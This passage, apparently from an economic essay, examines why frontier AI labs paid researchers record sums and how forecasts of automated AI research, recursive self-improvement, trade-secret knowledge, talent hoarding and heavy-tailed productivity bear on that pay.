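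宁 (2026), a Chinese commentator, comes closer to predicting a fall in pay. *AI 人才的天价年薪，定价权握在买方账本手里* describes the highest salaries as a "bottleneck premium" that belongs to the narrowest point in the process, not to the person working there. When the bottleneck moves, the market reprices that person, even if they stay in the same job. Automation could move the bottleneck, but 宁's argument would apply equally to any other cause. The link between high pay and approaching automation is therefore mostly an inference from what firms and forecasters expect.

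### Forecasts of automated AI research

In October 2025, Sam Altman announced that OpenAI aimed to build an "automated AI research intern" by September 2026 and a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028. He added, "We may totally fail at this goal", according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Sets 2026 Goal for AI Research Intern, Plans $1.4T Compute Push* (2025). The Decoder reported that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, described the 2028 system as fully autonomous and able to run independent research projects.

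In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had reached the first goal, an "intern" that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI kept the March 2028 date for the full researcher, which Fortune (2026) described as a system that could set its own research questions. But OpenAI now wrote of building one that "can work under human supervision", a weaker goal than full autonomy. The difference matters greatly for the pay of elite researchers, because a fully autonomous system could replace them, while a supervised one would still need people to oversee its work.

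Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, uses a stricter definition. In *Automating AI Research* (2026), he put the chance of "no-human-involved" AI research by the end of 2028 at 60% or more. By this he meant an AI system that could plausibly build its own successor autonomously. He also gave a 30% chance by 2027, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic co-founder maps out how recursive AI improvement could outpace the humans*. If that means the end of 2027, the two figures imply that, if no such system exists by then, there is about a 43% chance of one in 2028 (30 of the remaining 70 points). Clark is fairly confident that AI systems can already do much of the engineering, and perhaps all of it. He is less sure how much of the research they can automate, so his 60% depends partly on the assumption that they will become creative enough or won't need to be.

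The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, starts its model with coding, extrapolating from the research organisation METR's measurements of how long a coding task AI systems can complete. Its first milestone is the Automated Coder, the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for their work. Kokotajlo's median date for this milestone moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). His colleague Eli Lifland moved from early 2032 to mid-2030, according to AI Productivity's *AI Timeline Forecasters Just Moved Their Predictions 1.5 Years Closer* (2026). The group shortened its forecasts slightly again in its next update.

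Elite researchers would still be needed after the Automated Coder arrives, because research taste is automated at a later stage in the model. A laboratory might therefore have no human programmers left in 2028 and still be offering more than ever to hire people who can choose experiments.

In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (September 2026), Chan, Winter and colleagues predict that AI systems will automate most, and possibly all, AI research and development within a few years. They note that the length of task AI systems can complete has doubled about every three months since 2024, and tentatively extrapolate that by mid-2028 the systems will be able to do projects that take a human expert several months. The 22 authors include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, but also Pachocki and Clark, so the paper is not independent support for OpenAI's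 goal or Clark's forecast.

Most of these forecasts appeared after the contracts they might explain. Meta made its largest offers in the summer of 2025, before OpenAI announced its goal and almost a year before Clark's essay. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) is a better guide to what researchers believed at the time, because it reports interviews from August and September 2025 with 25 researchers from frontier laboratories, universities and elsewhere.

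Seventeen of the 25 interviewees expected AI systems to master coding first and then research. All the interviewees at frontier laboratories reported regular internal discussions of recursive self-improvement, and most thought the path to automated research was clear. Academics saw more obstacles. In six interviews, people worried about researchers losing their jobs or their relevance. One professor thought companies would need fewer researchers after recursive self-improvement and said, "You become irrelevant." This is close to the fourth step of the argument, though the professor was talking about risks, not pay.

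The sample probably leans towards people who take automation seriously. Field and colleagues invited 182 researchers, finding some by searching for papers on recursive self-improvement and recruiting others through personal contacts and recommendations. The study is still good evidence that the idea was common inside the firms while they were bidding.

### Those who expect delay

Even in this group, 16 interviews included technical doubts about explosive growth, although only two people clearly rejected the idea that AI systems could recursively improve themselves. Fifteen distinguished between having research ideas and carrying them out, and often expected the ideas to be harder. One doctoral student argued that most ideas are mediocre and a few are extremely valuable, while models tend to learn what is typical of their training data. Human experts with decades of experience also struggle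 to spot the exceptional ideas. Two others thought AI systems could easily produce ideas, but that telling good ones from bad would be the bottleneck.

The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy gave a blunter reason for delay in October 2025. When Dwarkesh Patel asked him about the bottlenecks for AI agents, he replied, "Actually making it work." FutureSearch (2025) quoted the remark to support its slower forecast. FutureSearch had worked on the timelines for *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI progress published that April, and had expected superhuman coders to take about three times as long to arrive as the other forecasters expected.

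AI systems have since improved enough to weaken the doubts about coding. This progress is weaker evidence against the doubts about ideas, because an AI system can excel at every task it is given and still be bad at choosing what to work on next.

### Whether progress needs rare insights

In June 2026 Anthropic answered these doubts by arguing that AI progress seldom depends on brilliant ideas. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, which Clark co-wrote, names two ideas that did change the field. One is the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. The other is the mixture-of-experts model, which uses only part of the network for each piece of text. Ideas like these arrive years apart, and in between researchers make something bigger, see what breaks, fix it and try again. Anthropic thinks its models are very good at this kind of work.

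Anthropic concludes that much of what advances the frontier can be automated even if AI systems never have a great idea. Clark had made the same argument in his essay, though he conceded that progress would be slower without new insights. Anthropic adds that research taste, the judgment that separates a great researcher from a competent one, may be another ability that AI systems lack for a while and then acquire, as happened with explaining jokes. More compute and data might not produce that judgment, in which case a new idea would be needed, but Anthropic considers this unlikely.

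The argument makes automation more plausible, but it also makes the pay harder to explain. If progress mostly comes from trying things, breaking them and fixing them, two laboratories with the same compute should advance at about the same speed, whoever works there, and neither would have much reason to pay $300 million for one person. Anthropic itself writes that large-scale research progress is "mostly a function of tools and resources". Taken literally, this suggests that elite researchers were never very decisive, even before automation.

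This problem has two possible solutions. Some people may be unusually good at building the automation, and a laboratory would pay for that even if later progress were routine. Or rare insights may matter more than Anthropic thinks. The venture capital firm Sequoia Capital takes the second position in *Why AI Labs Are Starting to Look Like Sports Teams*, claiming that everyone understands the next jump will require new breakthroughs and that talented people are the way to find them. This position explains the high pay well but gives less reason to expect it to end soon.

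### How a small lead could grow

Automation alone is not enough to support the second step of the argument. If every laboratory automated its research and then improved at the same steady rate, the first to automate would have a temporary advantage, but its lead would never grow.

Chan and colleagues explain how it might grow. Once AI systems match expert researchers, a laboratory can run as many of them as its chips allow. OpenAI can generate roughly ten trillion tokens (short pieces of text) a day, and AI models use about 500,000 tokens on a research task of up to eight hours, so its capacity is equivalent to 20 million researchers. This estimate could be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction, giving a range of 2 million to 200 million. These systems then improve the software so that the same chips can run more or better AI researchers, which improve it again. Chan and colleagues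 call this an intelligence explosion if it compresses years of progress into months or less.

New ideas also get harder to find, which slows progress. Chan and colleagues use a number called the returns to research effort to describe whether the growing workforce outweighs this effect. Progress accelerates if the number is above 1 and fades if it is below 1. They cite estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research, but the uncertainty ranges for two of them extend well below 1. Using average values, they calculate that each doubling of software quality would take 76% as long as the one before. If the first doubling took 4.5 months, progress would be ten times faster after about a year and a half.

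To illustrate what these figures could mean for a head start, suppose one laboratory fully automates its research six months before an otherwise identical rival. If software quality doubled every 4.5 months without accelerating, the leader's software would always be about 2.5 times as good as the rival's. On the accelerating path, it is about 2.6 times as good when the rival starts and more than seven times as good eight months later, because the same six-month lag then covers much more progress. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, also expects recursive self-improvement to widen the gap between a leading AI system and a rival a few months behind, which would make a winner-take-all outcome more likely.

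Ord also explains why the gap might stop growing. Each round of improvement takes time, which he calls the generation time, and the fastest kind of growth requires this time to shrink towards zero. Chan and colleagues note that large training runs can take three months or more. If nobody can shorten them, a laboratory six months ahead stays two generations ahead. That could still be a big advantage if each generation brings a large improvement.

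Compute is another limit. According to Chan and colleagues, the limited data available suggest that software alone could not produce an intelligence explosion if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. Nobody knows yet whether they must. Chan and colleagues also mention that even a huge number of mediocre researchers may not be able to replace one genius, so smarter AI systems could speed up research more than their model predicts. For the same reason, a laboratory with millions of competent AI researchers might still want its few exceptional humans.

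The leading laboratory could also lose its lead. In three of the interviews by Field and colleagues, researchers doubted that laboratories could keep their advantage secret, because employees change jobs, spies steal secrets and other people make the same discoveries. High pay may help a laboratory keep its employees, but competitors also use it to hire them away and learn what they know.

### What it is worth to be first

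Suppose two laboratories will each automate research within the same two years, with every day equally likely. If one of them moves its date a day earlier, its chance of being first rises by about one in 730. If being first is worth $100 billion, that day is worth about $137 million, and a researcher who saves the laboratory a little over two days is worth $300 million.

Hiring that researcher from the rival could be worth twice as much, because it also delays the rival by two days. 宁 says buyers price people this way, by asking how much they would lose if a competitor hired the person instead. But if both laboratories hire someone equally good from elsewhere, both dates move earlier and neither gains an advantage. Each still has to pay, since it would fall behind if it stopped. Epoch AI compares this to high-frequency traders, who spend huge sums to trade slightly faster with almost no benefit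 to society.

This calculation can justify almost any pay package. If the prize is $10 trillion, which is less than Epoch AI's estimate for a single year, a researcher has to save only half an hour to be worth $300 million. Dotan (June 2025) described "Pascal's wager" as "the play of the moment" in *AI Talent Wars Bring Unprecedented Pay Packages as Meta Throws Down*. Pascal argued that it is rational to bet on God's existence, however small the chance, because the possible reward is infinite. A firm that reasons this way about AI has no obvious point at which to stop bidding. The prize may explain why firms were willing to pay a lot, but the amounts must also depend on what the researchers could earn elsewhere and how much money the firms had.

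### The price of a benefit that may end

A simple formula shows how the expected date of automation affects the price. Suppose a researcher brings a laboratory a benefit of *b* dollars at the end of each year. After each year there is a chance *h* that automation ends the benefit for good. The laboratory prefers money now to money later, so it discounts future benefits at a yearly rate *r*.

The researcher's value today, *V*, has two parts. One is the first year's benefit. The other is the value of being in the same position a year from now, which the laboratory gets only if automation hasn't arrived. Discounting both by a year gives

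*V* = (*b* + (1 − *h*)*V*) / (1 + *r*),

and solving for *V* gives *V* = *b*/(*r* + *h*). The chance of automation works exactly like extra interest.

At a discount rate of 10%, many combinations of yearly income and automation risk give a value of $300 million, the disputed upper figure for Meta's packages. For example, a researcher who brings in $30 million a year forever is worth $30 million divided by 0.1, or $300 million. A researcher who brings in $150 million a year, with a 40% chance each year that automation ends that income, is worth $150 million divided by 0.5 (the discount rate plus the automation risk), which is also $300 million.

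| Yearly chance of automation (illustration) | Average number of useful years | Yearly benefit that gives a value of $300 million |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | no end | $30 million |
| 10% | 10 | $60 million |
| 20% | 5 | $90 million |
| 40% | 2.5 | $150 million |
| 60% | 1.7 | $210 million |

An outsider therefore can't tell from the $300 million price alone whether a firm is paying for judgment that will stay valuable or for a short period of work before automation. They would also need to know the researcher's yearly benefit to the firm or the firm's private forecast, and firms publish neither for individual researchers.

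The forecasts help a little. Clark's figures imply a chance of about 43% for 2028, close to the fourth row. Mark Zuckerberg, who was making the offers, guessed offhand five or ten years, which fits the second and third rows better.

The benefit can also end because the researcher leaves. If automation never comes but the researcher has a 30% chance of leaving each year, a benefit of $120 million a year is again worth $300 million. So a firm that behaves as if its researchers will be useful for only a few years may be expecting them to quit.

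### When automation gets closer

If the chance of automation rises and the yearly benefit stays the same, a researcher's value falls, most of all for people whose value depended on a long future. If the yearly chance rises by 20 percentage points, the value of a researcher who brought in $30 million a year forever drops from $300 million to $100 million. The value of one who brought in $150 million a year, but already faced a 40% yearly chance of automation, drops from $300 million to only $214 million.

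The chance of automation may also rise from year to year, as Clark's figures suggest. Suppose the benefit is $150 million a year and the chance of automation is 20% after the first year, 40% after the second and 60% after the third, with automation certain after the fourth. The researcher is worth $309 million at the start. The most a firm should pay to hire the same person falls to $238 million after one year, $186 million after two, $136 million after three and nothing after four. About three-quarters of the $309 million comes from the first two years.

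If this view is right, offers should shrink when forecasts of the time left before automation get shorter, as the AI Futures Project's did in early 2026. But the yearly benefit might rise at the same time, because a few days matter more near the end of a close race. If the yearly chance of automation rose from 40% to 60% and the yearly benefit from $150 million to $210 million, the price would stay at $300 million and an outside observer would see no change.

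### Long contracts and continued hiring

One objection is that firms that expected automation soon would not have signed researchers for four or six years. A four-year contract from the summer of 2025 runs past both OpenAI's target date and the date in Clark's forecast. The contract reportedly offered to Tulloch would have run until at least 2031.

The formula makes this look less odd. With a benefit of $150 million a year and a 40% yearly chance of automation, about 91% of the $300 million value comes from the first four years, so a four-year contract captures nearly all of it. The same contract is harder to explain for a researcher with a benefit of $30 million a year and no prospect of automation, since four years of that benefit are worth only $95 million today. To justify $300 million, the firm would have to keep that researcher much longer without paying much more, or expect their ideas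 to keep earning money after they left.

The length of a contract is also weak evidence of how long the firm is committed. Multi-year vesting gives researchers a reason to stay, but it doesn't force them to. Sequoia Capital calls AI employment agreements "short-term and liquid", unlike those of many athletes, and says anyone can be poached at any time. A guarantee that the firm must pay the later instalments even if it no longer needs the researcher would count against the short-window view. With a 40% yearly chance of automation, that researcher would have only about a one in five chance of still being useful in the fourth year. The public reports don't show whether Meta gave such guarantees. Paying in shares makes them less risky for the firm, because the later instalments are worth most if the company has done well.

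Continued hiring is also weak evidence against this view. A laboratory that expects to automate research in March 2028 still has good reason to hire people in 2026, especially people who can bring the date forward. Lilian Weng, a co-founder of Thinking Machines Lab, left it in 2026 to lead work on recursive self-improvement at OpenAI, according to Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026). Clark mentions the start-up Recursive Superintelligence, which raised $500 million to automate AI research. In both cases, firms are spending on people so that they will need fewer people later. Hiring beginners would be more surprising, because someone who needs three years of training might become useful just as research is automated.

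### A rise before the fall

The value of elite researchers could also rise and then collapse. In the previous section's bottleneck calculation, exceptional people gain value until AI systems take over the last tasks. OpenAI and Anthropic both expect something like the initial rise. OpenAI writes that the tasks hardest to automate will take up more of its researchers' effort and become the important bottlenecks. Anthropic expects each researcher to steer far more work than before, even if its AI systems never develop good taste.

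In that case, a researcher's yearly pay and the value of their remaining career can move in opposite directions. Suppose a researcher brings in $50 million in the first year, $100 million in the second and $200 million in the third, and then automation makes them dispensable. At a 10% discount rate, their remaining work is worth $278 million at the start, $256 million after one year and $182 million after two. Their annual salary would be highest just before automation, because the yearly benefit they bring has quadrupled, even though the value of their remaining work has fallen by a third.

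Record pay in 2027 or 2028 would therefore not help decide between the short-window view and the scarce-judgment view, since both predict it. The two views differ over what happens when AI systems can do research without people. If OpenAI meets its March 2028 target with a system that works under human supervision, the supervisors may still be scarce and very well paid. If Clark's "no-human-involved" system arrives instead and chooses experiments better than human researchers do, a laboratory would gain little from paying those researchers for their research taste.

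## The view that the prices say little about individual talent

A firm can have good reason to pay a researcher $200 million even if that person is hardly better than a colleague who earns $1 million. The researcher may know which of a rival's experiments failed, or the rival may suffer from losing them. The firm may also have overestimated the researcher, or have had so much money that the price hardly mattered. And if the big advances come from teams, paying a huge price for one member may be a mistake. If these explanations account for most of the money, the pay packages of 2025 are poor evidence that elite researchers are decisive, and a later fall in pay would be poor evidence that AI systems had replaced them.

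### Knowledge of a rival's experiments

Laboratories find good training recipes by trial and error, and the errors are expensive. A researcher who took part remembers which ideas failed, and a firm that hires this person can skip those experiments. Suppose a recruit helps the firm avoid 20 failed experiments that would have cost $10 million each (both figures are invented). The recruit has saved the firm $200 million without having a new idea. The advantage doesn't last, because methods change and other people learn what failed. A second recruit from the same team is worth much less, since both remember the same failures. Epoch AI lists this kind of knowledge as a possible cause of high pay, separate from the superstar effect.

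华尔街见闻 compares Chinese AI to the early semiconductor industry, where engineers knew manufacturing tricks that patents could not fully capture. In 2024 ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, hired Zhou Chang, who had worked at Alibaba on training models that handle both images and text, for on the order of ten million yuan a year. ByteDance soon made a breakthrough in that area, which became the basis of its Seedance model. Cheng Ye'an, a core contributor to the GLM-4.5 model at the start-up Zhipu, moved to its competitor Moonshot AI and worked mainly on coding agents, which were Zhipu's strength. Both companies seem to have been buying know-how, but an able researcher with no secrets might have helped too, so these cases don't show whether they were paying for know-how or talent.

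The headhunter's estimate that about 200 people in China can lead large-scale pretraining, the first stage of training a model, is more revealing. A ByteDance recruiter similarly put the number of core researchers on a list the company drew up in 2024 at a few hundred. The number is small partly because only a few companies have enough chips and data for people to gain the experience. Other people might do the job as well if they had ten thousand chips to learn on. So these researchers owe some of their high pay to where they happened to work.

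In other industries, firms gain technical know-how by recruiting engineers from employers that have more of it, a pattern called "learning by hiring", according to earlier research cited in *Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles* (2026). For AI, *AI Spillover is Different* (2025) used more than 460 million job records to trace moves between 16,000 American firms from 2010 to 2023. Recruits from "flat and lean" firms brought richer knowledge, apparently because such firms produce more versatile workers. A recruit's former employer therefore seems to matter, though versatility is as much a personal ability as it is knowledge.

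Google DeepMind's use of noncompete clauses is better evidence that this knowledge is valuable and quickly goes out of date. In June, Fortune (2025) reported that DeepMind was using them to keep some researchers from joining rivals for six to twelve months. Some senior researchers faced a year of paid leave, and one former employee said of such a wait, "That's forever in AI" (TechRepublic's *Some AI Talent 'In Despair' Reportedly About Google DeepMind's Noncompete Rules*). Paying researchers not to work makes most sense if their knowledge goes out of date during the leave, although in a close race a company also benefits from keeping an able researcher away from a rival for a year.

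DeepMind also introduced a six-month embargo on some strategically sensitive papers, as Nolan (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*. An embargo can raise insiders' pay, because a rival that can't read the results has more reason to hire someone who saw them.

### What the courts allow

Trade secret law protects a company's confidential information but not an employee's general knowledge, skill and experience, as *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) notes. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, tested this distinction in two lawsuits. In August 2025 it sued its former engineer Xuechen Li, alleging that he had admitted stealing secrets about its Grok models to take to OpenAI. A month later it sued OpenAI.

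xAI claimed that OpenAI was "lagging" in reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results, and wanted what Li knew about it, according to The Next Web's *Musk's trade secret case against OpenAI is dead* (2026). OpenAI replied that Li had never worked there and that it had acquired no secrets. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the suit in February 2026 and again, this time for good, on 15 June. She held that asking candidates about their past work is a routine part of hiring, as Bloomberg Law reported in *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026). The separate suit against Li, who denies wrongdoing, was still active at that point.

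Sarah Tishler, a lawyer whose comments Beck Reed Riden reproduced, said that even with a stronger complaint, xAI would have had to show that OpenAI received and used the secrets. That is hard to prove, because it isn't possible to tell from a finished model which tricks went into its training. The other prominent dispute is less relevant to AI research. Apple sued OpenAI in July 2026, and OpenAI countersued in November, alleging that Apple had learned about a planned device by rehiring someone who had spent six months at OpenAI (The Straits Times' *OpenAI countersues Apple for stealing trade secrets* (2026)).

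The xAI ruling makes it safer to hire from competitors, but it raises a problem for the view that firms pay for secrets. 华尔街见闻 reports that some candidates describe their team's methods in job interviews, and that interviews have become the most common way information leaks. A firm that can learn a secret in an interview doesn't need to pay the candidate $200 million for it. Firms must therefore be paying for something that takes longer to pass on, such as a feel for why a training run is going wrong. This is tacit knowledge, which people can use but can't easily write down.

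Secrets also can't explain the prices of people who knew few of them. Invezz's *Why is tech at war over AI talent?* (2025) reports that Meta had hired more than 50 researchers from rivals by August 2025, including more than 20 from OpenAI and 13 from Google. Meta may have wanted these researchers for their secrets, but it may also have wanted them for their ability, since OpenAI and Google had spent years hiring the best people they could find. But Ruoming Pang came from Apple, which was not one of the leading laboratories, and Matt Deitke came from a start-up. Neither was an obvious source of information about OpenAI's failed experiments, yet both reportedly got packages of $200 million or more.

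### Weakening a competitor

An employee of a large Chinese technology company described a more aggressive motive to 华尔街见闻. The company had identified a competitor's ten most important people and was trying to hire all of them. It encouraged any who refused to start their own companies and offered to help them find investors. The company gains no employee that way, so the point must be mainly to damage the competitor. This is one anonymous account, and the American evidence is more ambiguous. OpenAI's Mark Chen said that Meta had tried to recruit half of his direct reports, with a talent budget of $10 billion (Fortune (2025)), but a firm that just wanted the best researchers would have done the same.

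*Startup Acquisitions* (Benkert, Letina and Liu, 2023) shows that depriving a competitor of talent can be rational even when the buyer loses money on the hire itself. In its model, two firms compete in one market, a start-up works in another, and either firm could buy the start-up for its staff. One firm can bid first and knows the staff would suit it badly.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the start-up costs $10 million and its staff would bring this firm only $5 million. If the firm doesn't buy, there is a 50% chance that the staff suit its competitor very well, in which case the competitor would buy the start-up and the firm would lose $20 million in profit. Buying therefore costs the firm a net $5 million, while waiting costs it $10 million on average. So the firm buys, even though the staff would have been more useful where they were. Benkert and colleagues call this talent hoarding.

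They find that hoarding is most likely when there are few competitors, which is true of frontier laboratories. Hoarding is less common when firms bid at the same time, which the laboratories could do in 2025 because they all knew who the leading researchers were. Simultaneous bidding makes researchers more likely to go where they are most useful, but they are still expensive because every bidder counts the harm it would suffer if a competitor won.

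A ByteDance employee told 华尔街见闻 that the company keeps two teams of similar ability in some core areas, so that one can take over if a competitor hires the other. If this works, hardly anyone on those teams is decisive, but only because ByteDance pays for a second team.

Usually, though, hiring someone away hurts a competitor only if the competitor needed that person. The chance to deny a competitor an important researcher may double that researcher's price, but it gives a firm little reason to bid for an unimportant one. The exception is a person whose departure looks bad. According to *As top talent leaves Google DeepMind* (Kahn, 2026), Google's shares fell more than 5% after the news that Noam Shazeer and the Nobel laureate John Jumper were leaving. Investors may have been reacting to what the departures signaled as much as to the loss of the two men's work, and markets around the world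 were falling at about the same time.

### The winner's curse

Firms have to guess what a researcher will be worth, and the firm that guesses highest tends to win. Suppose a researcher would be worth $100 million to any of five firms, which estimate the value at $60 million, $80 million, $100 million, $120 million and $140 million. The estimates are right on average, but the bidding stops when the second-highest bidder drops out at $120 million, so the winner overpays by $20 million. Economists call this the winner's curse. Careful bidders protect themselves by offering less than they estimate the researcher is worth.

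A researcher's current employer has watched them work and probably has the best estimate of their talent, so a bidder should worry if that employer refuses to match its offer. Apple refused to match Meta's offer to Pang, but the offer was so far above Apple's pay scale that the refusal is weak evidence of what Apple thought of his work.

The winner's curse also matters less if a researcher is worth more to one firm than to another. A laboratory with more compute gains more from good judgment, so its higher bid need not be a mistake.

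There is little direct evidence that laboratories overestimated the people they hired. A note from Epoch AI raises a related possibility, that laboratories misjudge how much researcher quality matters in general. If they overestimate it, even the losing bids would be too high, which would make this a worse mistake than the winner's curse. But a firm can overpay for someone valuable, and the researcher in the example is still worth $100 million.

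### Money to spare

Meta could afford to make expensive mistakes. Even the disputed $300 million package, at $75 million a year, would have cost only about 0.1% of its 2025 capital budget. Paying 50 recruits at that rate, which nobody alleges it did, would have cost $3.75 billion a year, or about 5% of that budget.

宁 argues that how long such pay can last depends on the buyers' cash. The four largest cloud companies plan to spend more than $700 billion on capital projects in 2026, up from about $410 billion in 2025, and are increasingly borrowing to fund them. Chips and salaries are separate items in the accounts, but the companies pay for both from the same pool of money. If their spending starts to shrink and borrowing gets harder, 宁 expects pay to adjust too.

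This explains how Meta could pay so much, but not why it chose these people. Meta could also afford to pay its cooks $75 million a year. It doesn't, because other firms aren't offering them nearly that much and it can easily find more cooks. Rich buyers raise the price of something only if they want it and it is scarce. Meta also didn't keep hiring for as long as it had money. Invezz reports that it froze hiring in August 2025.

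A fall in pay after a cut in capital spending would fit both 宁's argument and the scarce-judgment view, because a laboratory with less compute also gains less from people who use compute well. A better test would be a laboratory that has already bought its chips and then faces higher borrowing costs. Its researchers would be as useful as before, so if it cut their pay anyway, their earlier pay probably depended on spare cash.

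### Credit for the work of teams

In *Why Sky-High Pay for AI Researchers Is Bad*, a February 2026 essay for Nature, Nathan Sanders and the security expert Bruce Schneier called the technology firms' hiring strategy misguided if its aim is to speed up science. Sanders and Schneier (2026) trace the strategy to the software industry's legend of the "10x engineer", who supposedly has ten times the impact of other engineers. They think it is better to invest in strong institutions, because institutions amplify what individuals can do and outlast them. Their examples, all the work of teams of dozens to thousands of people, include the detection of gravitational waves, CRISPR gene editing and AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes.

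Their main statistical evidence is *Team size matters* (Larivière, Sugimoto and colleagues, 2014), a study of 32.5 million papers published between 1900 and 2011. It compared each paper's citations with the average for its field and year, excluding self-citations. Papers with more authors had more impact throughout the period. In the natural and medical sciences, the advantage grew steadily up to about 45 authors and then levelled off. Lone authors wrote 87% of the papers in those fields in 1900 and 7% in 2011.

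Sanders and Schneier also cite a 2021 study by Aksnes and Aagaard, which found that the most cited scientists' biggest successes tend to have many authors, and a 2020 study by Li and colleagues, which found that Nobel laureates' teams have been growing. However, the advantage of large teams may have widened recently. *The Intertwined Rise of Collaboration Scale, Reference Diversity, and Breakthrough Potential* (2025) found that between 1970 and 1990, large teams' papers had only slightly more impact than small teams' papers.

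This is good evidence against the idea of the lone genius, but few people think Meta was hiring lone geniuses. The studies also count citations per paper, not per person. If a paper by ten people gets twice as many citations as a paper by one, it gets a fifth as many per author. Promising projects may attract more money and collaborators, so some large teams may be a result of success rather than its cause. Most importantly, a list of authors doesn't show how much the work depended on each of them.

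AlphaFold illustrates the problem. The paper on its second version had 29 named authors, and Nolan reported in August 2026 that 13 of them had since left DeepMind. When Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for the work, went to Anthropic that June, two other AlphaFold researchers soon followed. A firm that pays a lot for one prominent person may therefore get part of a team. A reader made a similar point on Schneier's blog, where the essay was reposted as *Academia and the “AI Brain Drain”*, saying that football is a team sport but a player like Cristiano Ronaldo still improves the whole team.

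Teamwork can make an exceptional person more valuable because, as in the O-ring model, someone who improves one task adds more when the rest of the team is good. Sanders and Schneier are right that stars may achieve little without a good institution, but the institution might also do worse without them.

They also mention that part of what a secretive laboratory pays may make up for the recognition researchers lose by not publishing, rather than reflect talent or teams. Companies that let researchers publish can hire them for roughly 20% less than companies that don't, though 20% is far too little to explain a nine-figure package.

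### Telling knowledge from ability

Payments for knowledge and for ability should differ most in how quickly they shrink after a researcher leaves a leading laboratory. Knowledge of recent experiments loses value every month, while skill at choosing experiments should last much longer. For example, two researchers might each be worth $200 million on the day they leave. One brings $160 million of knowledge about the former employer's experiments and $40 million of ability, while the other brings $40 million of knowledge and $160 million of ability. In this example, the knowledge loses half its value every six months and the ability loses none.

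| Time since leaving (illustration) | Value of the researcher hired mostly for knowledge | Value of the researcher hired mostly for ability |
|---|---|---|
| None | $200 million | $200 million |
| 6 months | $120 million | $180 million |
| 12 months | $80 million | $170 million |
| 24 months | $50 million | about $163 million |

DeepMind's noncompete clauses come close to a natural experiment. Someone with access to the offers could compare what rivals pay similar researchers after six months of leave and after twelve, to see whether offers fall as their knowledge ages. The comparison would have to allow for seniority, because those who wait longest probably know the most. A sharp drop in offers to a laboratory's staff after it publishes its methods would also suggest that rivals were paying for knowledge more than ability, since publication reveals what the staff know without changing their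 ability.

Google's 2024 deal with Character.AI suggests that it was paying for ability. The deal brought back Noam Shazeer, who had helped build an early chatbot system at Google in 2021 and then left. Google can hardly have been paying for its own secrets from three years earlier. But it got more than Shazeer from the deal, and he may have learned useful things at Character.AI, so the evidence is only suggestive.

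Knowledge and ability are also hard to separate within one person. Research taste probably comes in part from remembering many failed experiments, and someone who has seen hundreds of them may judge the next one better even when those results are out of date. Automation could separate the two. If AI systems run the experiments and keep the records, people will remember fewer of the results, and a firm will learn less by hiring a rival's researcher. Pay could then fall a long way even if human judgment were as useful as ever.

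## How unequal researchers' contributions are

If some researchers are many times better than their colleagues, firms could be right to compete for a few hundred people, regardless of what those people remember about a rival's failed experiments. No frontier laboratory has published records that would settle whether the differences are that large. Most of the good evidence is about scientists in other fields, and the figures for AI researchers come mainly from the opinions of small numbers of people.

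### Ability, output, credit and pay

Arguments about star researchers often confuse ability, output, credit and pay. Ability is what a person would achieve given the same problem, colleagues and compute as everyone else. Output is what they actually achieve, which also depends on luck and resources. Credit is the share of that output that other people attribute to them. Pay depends partly on the other three and partly on which other employers are trying to hire them.

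If two equally able researchers join a laboratory on the same day and one happens to get ten times as much compute, that researcher will probably produce more, be first author on more papers and receive better offers. The superstar effect may then widen the pay gap further.

Whether a researcher is decisive depends on what the laboratory would have achieved without them, which even a perfect measure of ability wouldn't show. A brilliant researcher isn't decisive if their deputy is equally brilliant, while a fairly ordinary one might be, at least for a few months, if nobody else understands the training code.

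### How small advantages multiply

Research output varies far more between people than height does. The tallest of a thousand men is only about 12% taller than average, but research output has a heavy-tailed distribution, which means a few people account for a large share of the total.

One possible reason is that research requires several skills whose effects multiply. Suppose there are six: choosing a problem, designing the experiment, writing the code, running the experiment efficiently, interpreting the result and persuading colleagues to use it. Someone who is 1.5 times as good as a typical researcher at each of them is 1.5⁶, or about 11 times, as productive. If the effects added up instead, the same person would be only 1.5 times as productive.

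If productivity is the product of many independent skills, its logarithm is the sum of the logarithms of those skills. Sums of many independent quantities tend to follow a normal distribution, so productivity itself would be roughly lognormal, with most people fairly close together and a few far more productive. Epoch AI points out that this could produce large gaps in pay even without the superstar effect.

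Researchers like the one in the example would be very rare. If about 16% of researchers are at least 1.5 times as good as the typical one at any given skill, and the skills are unrelated, only about one in 60,000 is that good at all six. But about one in 140 would be at least 11 times as productive overall, because being exceptional at some skills can make up for being ordinary at others.

William Shockley, a co-inventor of the transistor, counted publications at American laboratories in *On the Statistics of Individual Variations of Productivity in Research Laboratories* (1957). He found that some scientists produced at least fifty times as many as others, with a roughly lognormal spread. Pay varied much less than output, since a researcher had to produce 30% to 50% more to get a 10% raise. Pay may now vary more than output at frontier AI laboratories, where Epoch AI roughly estimates that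 a superstar earns 30 times as much as a typical colleague.

The multiplication also assumes that each person works alone. In a laboratory, colleagues or AI systems might supply four of the six skills equally well to everyone. The exceptional researcher would then be 2.25 times (1.5²) as productive as the typical one, instead of 11 times. Partial automation could therefore narrow the gap between researchers even while it raises the value of the skills in which they still differ.

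### What publication records can and can't measure

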